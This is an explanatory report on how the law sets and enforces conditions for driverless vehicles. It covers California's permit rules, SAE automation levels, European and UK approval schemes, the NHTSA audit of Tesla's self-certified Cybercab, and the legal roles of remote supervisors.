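# Enforcing the legal conditions under which vehicles may drive without a human driver

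## What does the law require before a vehicle may drive with no one at the wheel?

A driverless vehicle relies on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for a sustained period. Laws that allow such vehicles on public roads specify where and when they may drive, how they must behave, who must watch over them, what they must carry on board and what their makers must report. An authority then has to check whether the vehicles meet these conditions. Traffic law is of little help because it relies on a licensed person behind the wheel.

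California has regulated autonomous vehicles for longer than most places. Its legislature permitted testing in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first allowed vehicles without a driver in April 2018. The DMV made its largest revision of the rules since then on April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). By September 2025, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state.

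That same month, on the night of September 26 to 27, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The car pulled over and connected the officers to a Waymo employee, KTNV reported, but they wrote no ticket. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol explained in Newsday (2025) that police could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, although they can leave a parking ticket with the car.

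A moving violation counts against the driver's own licence, as DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, and an automated driving system has no licence. Under California's legal definitions, no one inside the car can count as the driver in its place. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose definitions also govern commercial service, defines a "driver" as a natural person in control of the vehicle when it is *not* in autonomous mode, and a passenger as someone with no role in operating it. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of AV noncompliance instead of ticketing a driver. The state exercises most of its control, though, through the conditions that a manufacturer accepts before its vehicles carry anyone.

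### The vocabulary that the law borrows

Lawmakers took their terms from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). California's rules cite the April 2021 edition by date, so a new edition would not by itself change the law.

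The levels depend on who performs the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. The task includes spotting a cyclist, slowing, signaling and steering around her, but not deciding to go to the airport or choosing the route. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (iTeh Standards), the joint edition from SAE and the International Organization for Standardization, supplies most of the driving examples in this table.

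| Level | What the system does | Who acts when it cannot carry on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, with limited detection of hazards | The driver, who supervises throughout | On a highway the feature holds the lane and the gap to the car ahead while the driver watches the road |
| 3 | Performs the whole dynamic driving task in set conditions | A fallback-ready user in the driver's seat | The ADS drives in a freeway jam, reaches a crash scene and requests that the user steer around it |
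| 4 | Performs the whole dynamic driving task in set conditions | The ADS | A robotaxi in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard flashers, pulls onto the shoulder and parks |
| 5 | Performs the whole dynamic driving task wherever a human could drive | The ADS | An owner sends an empty car to the airport to fetch the family |

The important legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, a licensed person is still driving and is subject to ordinary traffic law. California requires a permit from Level 3 upward, and the driver's seat can be empty only from Level 4. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may offer a Level 2 feature on some roads and a Level 3 feature on others. It also describes the role the designers gave the human, regardless of what the human does, so a person who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver.

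Because automation levels are defined by a system's design, which the manufacturer knows best, a manufacturer could avoid the permit rules by describing a more advanced system as Level 2. California therefore lets the DMV determine the level from any relevant information, including demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media coverage.

The set conditions in the table are called the operational design domain (ODD). They are the road types, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which the maker designed the ADS to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two simple examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather.

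Fallback is the response when something breaks or the vehicle leaves its ODD. At Level 3, the ADS requests help and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready. Some failures, such as a burst tyre, need no request because the user feels the car lurch and takes the wheel. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to manage the fallback alone. If the trip cannot continue, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. On a freeway, the car might stop on the hard shoulder or in the lane where it was already travelling.

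In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress that "minimal risk" means only the least risky state available in the circumstances, which may not be safe. They compiled nearly 30 reasons why a vehicle might have to stop, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and interference by the people inside. A vehicle that reaches its minimal risk condition as designed can still block other traffic, including buses. According to the California State Assembly, 911 calls in San Francisco described driverless cars stopped in travel lanes for anything from minutes to hours, many of them on streets with buses or cycle lanes.

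### Five kinds of condition

California separates testing from deployment, which is operation on public roads outside a test programme. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Article 3.8 of the state's vehicle regulations, contains the deployment rules. Section 228.08 lists what a manufacturer must certify, describe or submit to get a permit. Much of the section consists of certifications about how the manufacturer designed the vehicle, and proving that one of these is false is different from proving that a vehicle drove badly on one trip. Other jurisdictions use type approval or the manufacturer's self-certification instead of this permit system.

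The most concrete requirements limit where and when the vehicles may drive. The manufacturer must identify the operational design domain (ODD) and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. It must disclose any geofences (boundaries on a digital map) and the conditions that the vehicles cannot handle reliably, such as certain weather, traffic or road features. Each local authority must receive a list of every public road that the vehicles will use there, with the starting date, days and times. The manufacturer needs new approval before it moves into a new area, adds a type of road, changes its hours or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Heavy trucks may use only specified routes. They must avoid local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between depots or other non-residential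 sites.

Proving a breach of these limits requires showing that the vehicle was driving at a place or time its permit does not allow, and that its automated driving system (ADS) was engaged. The limits apply only to autonomous operation, so an employee could drive the same car on the same street without breaching them.

A vehicle that drives itself outside its operational design domain (ODD) is not necessarily violating the rules. The iTeh Standards text allows an automated driving system (ADS) to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs a fallback. California requires the manufacturer to explain in advance how the vehicle will react outside its ODD, and one permissible reaction is to continue to a safe place to stop. Police may also direct a vehicle out of its ODD. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the DMV foresaw that an emergency detour might do this to a heavy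 truck and require it to reach a minimal risk condition. An investigator therefore needs to know why the vehicle left its ODD, how long it stayed outside, and whether it reacted as described in the manufacturer's application.

Weather limits are harder to check. The manufacturer must describe how its vehicles recognise weather bad enough to require a stop, so it partly sets the threshold itself. A nearby weather station can show that it rained hard, but the authority needs the vehicle's own data to show that the rain at its sensors passed the threshold.

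Since July 1, 2026, emergency officials have been able to close an area to a manufacturer's fleet without warning by sending a geofencing message. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid the area. This rule applies to Level 4 and 5 vehicles with a weight rating below 10,001 pounds. Comparing the timestamps of the message and the instruction would show whether the manufacturer responded late. As worded, the deadline applies only to the instruction, and the rule sets no time by which all the vehicles must have left.

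A single broad certification covers how the vehicle must behave on the road. The manufacturer declares that the automated driving system (ADS) is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances that apply to the driving task in its operational design domain, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. The manufacturer must also update the system by the date a change in traffic law takes effect. If it has sold or leased the car, it must not let the ADS drive on public roads until the car has the released update. A missed update is easy to prove from the software version and the date.

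The San Bruno turn was almost as simple, since two officers watched it happen. The safety exception makes other cases harder. Suppose a car crosses a solid line to give a fallen cyclist more room. Its position proves that it crossed, but whether it needed to depends on the cyclist, the oncoming traffic and the space to brake. The best record of these is usually the car's own sensor data. It is also harder to prove that a certification was false than to prove an offence. One illegal U-turn proves that a vehicle broke the law once, but it is weak evidence that the manufacturer lied when it certified that the ADS was designed to obey the law. The same turn by many cars over several weeks, after the company knew about the first, would be much stronger evidence.

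Before a vehicle may drive with no one at the wheel, its manufacturer must certify that the vehicle has a communication link through which it can get remote support and transmit its location and status. The manufacturer must monitor the vehicle and the link continuously, using a redundant network, and explain what happens if the link weakens or fails. Passengers must have a two-way channel to the support staff. Since July 1, 2026, light Level 4 and 5 vehicles have also needed an emergency telephone line. The line must be staffed whenever the vehicle is on a public road, and someone with "situational awareness" of the vehicle must answer within 30 seconds. The staff who answer must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Separate rules cover their training and licences.

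Logs of the link, call records and staff rosters would show a failure to meet this condition. It is also one of the few conditions that an authority can test without the company's data. A fire officer can call the number and time how long it takes someone to answer. That time doesn't show whether the person who answers understands the scene. To check that, an inspector would have to see what was on the operator's screen, or stage an exercise and judge the answers.

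Inspectors can check most of the equipment requirements by looking at the vehicle. The cabin must have a visual indicator that shows when the automated driving system is engaged, and the vehicle must be able to display or transfer its owner's or operator's details after a crash or when police need them. A car without a steering wheel and pedals must either meet the federal vehicle safety standards or have a federal exemption, which the manufacturer must show police on request. An inspector can find a missing indicator in a parked car, but finding one that lights up at the wrong moment requires a test drive or a comparison with the system's log. Protection against cyber-attack is the hardest requirement to check, because the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets "appropriate and applicable current industry standards", and somebody has to decide which standards are appropriate before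 anyone can say that the vehicle fell short.

Finally, the manufacturer must keep records and report to the DMV. Its application must include copies of the notices to local authorities, a plan for dealing with first responders and a privacy disclosure. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must report collisions, cars stranded in traffic, certain system failures and miles driven. If it has no collisions, strandings or system failures to report, it must file a statement saying so. This rule is sensible because a manufacturer that files nothing is in breach, and the DMV can see that from its own records.

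If a company files its report on time but leaves out a stranded car, the filing won't show the omission. To find it, the authority needs a second source, such as a police log, a passenger's complaint or a bystander's video. Before the 2026 rules, the DMV learned of stranded vehicles only through social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. It can still use such sources, and they now give it grounds to demand information from the manufacturer.

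### What a record can settle

A clerk or a short program could check some of these conditions by comparing a record with the permit or the rule. These include the permitted hours and streets, the 30-second telephone limit and the two-minute geofence limit. If the record is reliable, two honest people would reach the same answer. Any dispute will be about the factual question of whether the record is genuine and complete. That question is serious because the manufacturer usually keeps the record.

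Other conditions require judgment, including the most important one. To grant a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the ADS does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Inside Global Tech, in a legal analysis of the rules, notes that they do not define this phrase. They do define "imminent hazard", the ground for immediate action, as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish, but applying even this definition requires a prediction.

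To establish that a risk is unreasonable, the authority would need to know how often the vehicles cause harm over a great many journeys, because the log of a single journey is not enough. It would also need to choose something to compare the vehicles with and decide how much harm is too much. California leaves both choices to the DMV.

Many cases involve both sorts of question. For example, a robotaxi might stop in a traffic lane and stay there for 40 minutes. Its record shows where it stopped and for how long. But the manufacturer had to explain how its vehicles move clear of active lanes "to the extent practicable", and whether this one could practicably have reached the kerb depends on where cars were parked, what fault stopped it, and how much risk another 50 metres of driving would have added.

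Numerical rules are easier to enforce, and a company can tell in advance whether it complies, but there are reasons not to write every requirement as a number. An operator who answers within ten seconds could meet a response-time limit without having any idea what the car is doing. More importantly, a numerical rule covers only what its drafters foresaw. Kröger and Brettin's list includes a category for causes that the designers never considered, including combinations of events that nobody imagined. An open standard such as "unreasonable risk" can at least cover those causes, but the authority must be able to defend its judgement against a manufacturer that knows the system far better and holds most of the data.

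## Who decides that a vehicle meets the conditions?

A vehicle may be judged to meet its conditions before or after it carries passengers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal equipment standards, and each state chooses how closely to check the vehicles before letting them drive. European authorities approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Britain has passed a law under which the government will authorise the vehicle and separately license the company that runs it.

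On September 3, 2026, Tesla began charging for rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla itself had certified the car. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, opened an audit of that certification. The dispute is a useful test of the routes in this table.

| Route | Who decides before service begins | What they examine |
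|---|---|---|
| US federal self-certification | The manufacturer | Its own evidence that the vehicle meets the equipment standards |
| US federal exemption | NHTSA | The manufacturer's case that the vehicle is as safe overall as one that meets the standards |
| Texas authorisation | Texas Department of Motor Vehicles | Declarations, safety documents, insurance and a recording device |
| California deployment permit | California DMV | Test mileage, incident reports, certifications and a safety case |
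| EU type approval | A national approval authority, with a technical service | Design documents, the manufacturer's safety management, and tests |
| UK authorisation and licensing | The transport secretary | The vehicle's driving, and separately the operator's fitness |

### Self-certification under US federal law

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. The manufacturer decides which standards apply to its vehicle and whether the vehicle meets them. If it does, the manufacturer certifies the vehicle and can then sell it. NHTSA investigates later if a certified vehicle appears not to meet a standard.

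The manufacturer carries full legal responsibility for the certificate. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* explains that a federal statute (49 U.S.C. § 30115) forbids a company to issue a certificate if, with reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or materially misleading. NHTSA cannot prove a breach by measuring the car alone, because it also needs to know how the company reached its conclusion.

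NHTSA has little power to intervene before a company launches a driverless vehicle. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, said in Insurance Journal (2025) that it could force a recall but could not require Tesla to get any approval before launching a robotaxi.

The certificate also covers less than a passenger might expect. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the federal standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. The standards apply to the vehicle's equipment, so a car could meet them all and still drive badly.

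A manufacturer that can't meet a standard may apply for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. In this case, NHTSA does decide in advance. According to WardsAuto, the company must submit a detailed analysis, with test results, showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one without an exemption. Each exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

NHTSA announced in June 2025 that it would speed up these reviews. It hoped to cut them to "months", according to Wccftech's *Tesla Shares Rise By 4% After NHTSA Letter*, and to write terms into the exemptions that would keep the vehicles under oversight. Such terms would give NHTSA some control over vehicles in service, which a manufacturer's own certificate doesn't.

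### Permits and authorisations in the states

Ahsan and colleagues compared the January 2026 rules of nine states and the District of Columbia, and sorted most of them into three models. Georgia and North Carolina require compliance with federal standards and traffic law, registration and insurance, and have no programme specific to automated vehicles. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a self-certification filed with a state agency, and some reporting. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require the operator to get permission from a public authority before it starts operating.

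The groups are only approximate. The same comparison describes Pennsylvania's method as self-certification with elaborate guidelines, and the District of Columbia still requires a human safety driver. Wyoming fits none of the groups and only encourages operators to notify the state before they arrive. The comparison draws on legal texts, agency documents and interviews. It contains no crash rates for each regulatory model, so it can show how much work each model creates for officials but not which one leads to safer driving.

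California has the most demanding permit requirements. Before applying, the manufacturer of an ordinary light vehicle must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. Inside Global Tech puts the total at 100,000 miles for driverless service, because the manufacturer must test first with a driver and then without one.

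The manufacturer then sends the California DMV its certifications, a description of its safety case, and its reports of collisions, braking events and stranded vehicles from the past year. Whoever completes a plan or report signs it under penalty of perjury. The DMV has 30 business days to say whether the application is incomplete and, once it is complete, another 30 business days to send back anything deficient. If the manufacturer doesn't fix the problems within a year of first applying, the application expires. For a driverless vehicle, the DMV must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving anything.

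Under section 228.10, the DMV "shall approve" a complete application once the manufacturer's testing satisfies the DMV that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. Despite the word "shall", the permit is discretionary in practice, because the DMV decides what testing is enough. If the DMV refuses, the manufacturer has 60 days to request a hearing.

Section 228.10 does not require DMV staff to test the vehicle themselves. They judge the manufacturer's testing from documents and may consult outside experts on the safety case. The application fee is $3,275, which would cover little of an expert's time.

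The permit has no expiry date, but Section 228.12 requires the manufacturer to get DMV approval to change what the permit allows. Besides the changes to area, roads, hours and speed already described, this applies to adding a vehicle model, changing the level of automation or removing a restriction, such as one on weather. Each change for an ordinary light vehicle requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates commercial passenger transport.

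Texas requires much less. Operators have needed its authorisation since May 28, 2026. (Ahsan and colleagues give September 1, 2025, the date the underlying statute took effect.) Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* lists the main requirements. The operator must declare that it complies with federal rules, carry insurance, and use vehicles that have a recording device and can reach a minimal risk condition. It must also file safety documents and information for emergency services.

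Texas does not define an operational design domain (ODD) for the vehicles. It requires no periodic renewal, only an update within 30 days of a material change, and it bars cities from adding their own rules. Both Texas and California issue permission before driverless service starts, but the California official must be satisfied about the risk, while the published Texas requirements mostly call for a complete file.

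All the states in the three groups require vehicles to comply with the federal standards, and they generally accept the manufacturer's statement that a vehicle does. A false federal certificate would therefore undermine a vehicle's legal standing in all of these states. The states have limited power to stop relying on manufacturers' statements, because vehicle design is a federal matter. Inside Global Tech warns that federal law might override even California's requirements for an indicator light in the cabin and a voice link for emergency crews.

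### Type approval in Europe and Asia

Under European type approval, a manufacturer must get approval from a national authority before it sells a vehicle. The authority usually relies on a technical service, an independent testing organisation, to do the examining. For driverless vehicles, the main text is Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022.

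The manufacturer submits a description of the ADS and its ODD, a safety analysis, and an account of how the company manages safety. The authority or its technical service audits these, checks whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible, and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. Approval covers the vehicle type, but each member state can still regulate where approved vehicles drive and what services they offer.

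In November 2026, Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* reported that the EU also limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 driverless vehicles of one model a year. The same report described Tesla's plan to build a million Cybercabs a year near Berlin from 2029. Tesla could not register nearly that many in the EU without a change in the law.

Many of the technical rules come from a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations. Countries that apply a UN regulation accept each other's approvals under it, so a manufacturer does not need a separate approval in each country. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a much narrower task than driverless service in a city. Two other regulations cover cybersecurity and software updates. The forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a wider draft regulation for automated driving systems. Under the draft, an authority would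 audit the manufacturer's safety management, assess a safety case, test the vehicle, and monitor its record in service.

Germany legislated before the EU did. Under its 2021 law on autonomous driving and a 2022 ordinance, the Federal Motor Transport Authority decides whether a vehicle is technically fit, and an authority in the relevant state decides whether it may drive in a particular area. Separating these decisions works well because a vehicle that copes with one town may encounter something in the next that its designers never considered, such as a tram junction or a steep, narrow street.

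Japan also divides the decision. The transport ministry approves the ADS and the conditions in which it may drive, and since April 2023 driverless operation has also required a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. Ahsan and colleagues report that, for its Level 3 approval in 2021, Honda had to provide, among other things, a hazard analysis, a safety case and evidence that its backup hardware worked. They criticize the Japanese process as slow and hard to scale.

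China combines mandatory national standards, tests in set traffic scenarios, and pilot zones in cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Its regulators can also access vehicle data in real time, so they do not have to wait for manufacturers' reports. However, outsiders find it hard to see how the authorities reach their decisions.

### Two permissions in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes the company responsible for the driving from the company that runs the service. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle if it passes a "self-driving test", meaning it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines both "safely" and "legally" in terms of risk. A vehicle drives "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so one illegal U-turn would not by itself show that it had failed the test.

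Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The entity must show that it is of good repute, has sound finances and can do the job. If nobody on board could take over the driving, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown.

If a robotaxi runs a red light, an investigator can consider whether the vehicle should keep its authorisation. If it breaks down and blocks a junction for an hour while nobody answers the phone, the investigator can consider whether the operator should keep its licence. Where two companies share these responsibilities, they could blame each other, for example when a software fault stops a car and a slow response leaves it there. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full system into effect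 in the second half of 2027.

### The audit of the Cybercab

Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab met all *applicable* federal standards. NHTSA's one-page *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened audit query AQ26002, in which the agency set out to examine the process and technical data behind that claim, especially how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car. NHTSA estimated that the audit concerned 1,000 vehicles, although Tesla had put only about 40 into service at launch.

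A week later, on September 10, the agency sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company had to answer them under oath. Incomplete answers could bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*.

Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) goes through the requests standard by standard. The most awkward request for Tesla concerns FMVSS 135, under which "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", which the Cybercab lacks. Other requests concern dashboard symbols, the display of the selected gear, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, mirrors, and warning lights for stability control.

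Tesla could have arrived at its certificate in at least two ways, and NHTSA asked about both. Tesla may have reasoned that a rule about a foot control cannot apply to a car that nobody drives. That argument makes some sense, but NHTSA had already stated publicly that the maker of a vehicle without a foot-operated brake could not certify it to FMVSS 135, so Tesla would need the agency to change its position.

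The other possibility is that Tesla certified the car with a temporary steering wheel and pedals and then removed them. Removing them might breach the federal law against making required safety equipment inoperative. The car that Tesla certified would also differ from the one carrying passengers. Tesla acknowledges in its guide for emergency crews that some Cybercabs have a steering wheel and pedals for testing, but this doesn't establish that it used those cars for certification.

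dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026) reported that NHTSA also asked whether a human could drive the car, whether occupants could move it from the touchscreen, and what limits Tesla placed on its speed, operating area and hours. In a 2022 rule, the agency had written that further changes to the standards would "likely be necessary" before a company without an exemption could sell a vehicle that only an ADS could drive. Tesla has no exemption, and in its final request NHTSA asked the company to explain how the car could be legal to sell.

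The answers were due on September 30. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla met that deadline, but the public version of its reply is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

This keeps the answers from passengers, competitors, state officials and anyone else who might want to test Tesla's reasoning, though NHTSA has the full reply. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* found three Tesla documents in the public file, but only the 30-page guide for emergency crews had any readable substance. The guide covers roads and weather and explains how a firefighter can move the car using its touchscreen, but it does not explain how Tesla certified the brakes or mirrors.

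NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether to accept the confidentiality claim or require a public version. Parts of the claim may well be justified, since test results and engineering drawings can be valuable to a rival. A legal argument about the meaning of "foot control" seems harder to justify as a trade secret. A public version could leave out the test data and still show which standards Tesla considered inapplicable, and why.

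After Tesla replied, UA.News reported that NHTSA had not yet said that the Cybercab failed to meet any standard. Meanwhile, Tesla announced that it would sell the car to selected private buyers for about $30,000, according to *Tesla Cybercab* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. The certificate would matter more if Tesla sold many cars, because an exemption would cap the number.

Soha reported that crash data NHTSA released on November 16 included eight Cybercab collisions. Four involved cars driving themselves in Austin, all at under 5 miles per hour and without injuries. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver. Tesla withheld its descriptions of these four as confidential too. Eight collisions, half of them with a human supervising, are far too few to show whether the driverless car is safe, and they have no bearing on whether its certificate was true.

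### The route that Zoox took

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried Tesla's approach earlier, in 2022, when it self-certified a carriage-style vehicle that also lacked human controls. NHTSA opened an investigation. The standoff lasted about two years and ended when Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

Zoox applied for an exemption on August 22, 2025. In July 2026, NHTSA exempted its vehicle from parts of eight standards, which allowed Zoox to start charging for rides. In return, Zoox had to accept the annual limit on vehicle numbers and remove or cover every statement that its vehicles fully complied with the federal standards. Tesla claims that its Cybercab fully complies with those standards, and the Cybercab is not subject to the limit.

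### Speed, responsibility and prior scrutiny

Supporters of self-certification usually argue that it is quick and makes clear who is to blame. Tesla, for example, started charging for Cybercab rides without waiting for the agency, whereas Zoox waited about 11 months after it applied and roughly four years after it first certified its vehicle. Delay harms the public as well as the company if the vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers. Self-certification also spares the agency from examining thousands of uncontroversial vehicles, so it can concentrate on the doubtful ones.

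Responsibility is also clear on paper, because Tesla signed the certificate and no official approved it. If the certificate is false, Tesla can't say that the government checked the car and found nothing wrong. An authority that has approved a vehicle might be slower to admit that the vehicle has a problem, because it has its own decision to defend.

Self-certification works best when a standard sets a measurable result. If a rule gives a maximum stopping distance, NHTSA can buy the car, brake hard and measure, so a company that lies about the distance runs a serious risk of getting caught. But the dispute over the Cybercab's missing brake pedal is about what the rule means, not about the facts. Under self-certification, the company with the most to gain answers that question first, and it can then carry passengers for months while the agency considers whether it agrees.

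Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of engineering, said on an earnings call that the company had for years been "open and honest" with NHTSA about its plans. If so, the agency knew the Cybercab was coming, and the two sides could have settled the meaning of "foot control" long before September. NHTSA had no power to make Tesla wait for an answer.

Under Europe's system of prior approval, an authority would have had to settle the question of the brake pedal before the first sale. NHTSA did settle it for Zoox by granting an exemption. But passengers would have learned little about their safety from a ruling on the pedal, because a brake pedal is of no use in a car with no driver. They need the ADS to notice a cyclist and stop, and the federal certificate does not cover that.

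Texas did not fill the gap. It had the operator's declarations and safety documents, including a declaration that the vehicle met the federal standards. California would have had more evidence about the driving, since Tesla would have needed test miles, incident reports and a safety case that satisfied the DMV. But California would have been no better placed than Texas to deal with the pedal, because in both states the manufacturer itself certifies that the vehicle meets the federal standards.

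Approval also has weaknesses. The authority still works largely from material that the manufacturer prepared, and it needs staff who can judge the quality of a safety argument without being swayed by its length. Ahsan and colleagues rate the permit model as the most burdensome for a state's officials, and they criticise European type approval for updating its rules slowly and allowing little flexibility over the ODD. Reviewing vehicles in advance doesn't guarantee openness either. When manufacturers worried about outside experts seeing their safety cases, the California DMV promised to require the experts by contract to keep the safety cases confidential.

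Self-certification is reasonable for equipment that an inspector can measure afterwards. The case for an independent decision beforehand is much stronger when the question is whether a standard applies at all or whether the ADS drives well enough, because a mistake on either point can put a whole fleet on the road before anyone corrects it.

NHTSA may resolve the legal problem by changing the rule. It is working on eight sets of amendments for automated vehicles, and on June 26, 2026 it published a proposal to modernise the brake standard. The Next Web expected the agency to adopt the change by the end of 2026, while Primary Ignition thought it unlikely to take effect before 2028. NHTSA insists that the existing standards remain in force until then. A new rule could make future Cybercabs legal, but it would not settle whether Tesla's certificate was true when the first ones went into service.

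## When must a human still supervise, and how can that be checked?

A company can avoid nearly all the requirements for driverless vehicles by keeping a licensed person responsible for the driving. So the same car with similar software may need a driverless permit in one service and only an ordinary driver in another. When the driver's seat is empty, people usually still supervise the car, but from an office that police and passengers can't see.

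### Driver assistance or driverless operation?

When Tesla began selling rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025, an employee sat in the driver's seat and supervised software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla treats this as a Level 2 system, so the employee is the driver, and police can ticket them if the car runs a red light. Tesla had started in Austin, Texas, a month earlier with an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but not steer it. It later ran cars there, including the Cybercab, with no employee on board.

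Tesla chose the classification in both Texas and California. Texas relies on the operator's declarations, but the California DMV can disagree with a manufacturer about the level. Two definitions in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* support it in such a dispute. One covers vehicles "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, as well as vehicles that can already do so. Under the other, a vehicle can still be an autonomous test vehicle when someone on board monitors it and takes over if necessary. A company therefore can't reclassify a prototype robotaxi as a driver-assistance car just by putting an employee behind the wheel.

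The DMV could argue that Tesla's Bay Area cars meet the first definition because Tesla is developing their software for driverless service and already runs driverless cars in Texas. Tesla could reply that the level depends on the role the designers gave the human, and that they designed this version for a driver who watches the road throughout. To decide, the DMV would need design documents, the instructions to drivers and a comparison of the software in the two services. A ride in the car would not be enough, because a good Level 2 system and a Level 4 prototype can drive the same street in the same way.

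If Tesla's Level 2 system were reclassified as autonomous, Tesla would have to stop charging for rides until it had a deployment permit, because California forbids companies to charge the public for rides in autonomous test vehicles. But the Level 2 label also keeps Tesla's miles from counting toward the 50,000 test miles that a manufacturer needs before driverless testing, because those must be autonomous miles driven under a testing permit. In July 2026, Waymo was the only company with permission to run a commercial driverless passenger service in California, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026).

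California's rules would have made Tesla's first arrangement in Austin easier to classify. They define the driver's seat as a position from which a person can perform the dynamic driving task. Someone in the passenger seat who can only stop the car isn't in that position, so Tesla would have needed a driverless permit. An inspector could confirm this by looking at the car's controls.

### Who supervises, and with what powers?

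The law uses several titles for people who supervise a vehicle, and their powers differ more than the titles suggest.

| Role | Where the person is | What the person must be able to do | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver (California) | Driver's seat | Take over immediately at any time | Yes, for the right class of vehicle, with a DMV test permit |
| Fallback-ready user | Driver's seat | Take over after a request or an evident failure | Yes, because this person becomes the driver |
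| Remote driver (California) | Outside the vehicle | Steer, brake and accelerate in real time | Yes, for the right type of vehicle, with a DMV remote driver permit |
| Remote assistant (California) | Outside the vehicle | Give advice or new goals, and stop the vehicle | Yes, but no DMV permit |
| Technical supervisor (Germany) | Usually a control centre | Switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres | Yes, for the vehicle's class |

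Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street. A remote assistant might tell the automated driving system (ADS) that it may cross the solid line to get past. The ADS still steers, and it still brakes if a cyclist appears. A remote driver would steer around the van and have to brake for the cyclist. At 20 miles per hour, the car travels about 4.5 metres during a half-second connection delay, so a slow or broken link is much more dangerous when a remote driver is in control.

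Companies have an incentive to describe remote driving as assistance, because the rules for assistants are lighter. The DMV can check by looking at the equipment, since an applicant for a driverless testing permit must describe and photograph the devices that its remote staff use. The DMV's examples include steering wheels, joysticks and keyboards. A steering wheel would suggest that the staff do more than give advice. The vehicle's log would be better evidence, because it could show whether the staff sent a route for the ADS to follow or a stream of steering and braking commands.

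Companies can also use both remote control and remote guidance. Tesla lets a person control a car remotely only after its staff have tried all other options, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, while Waymo's remote staff guide cars that get stuck.

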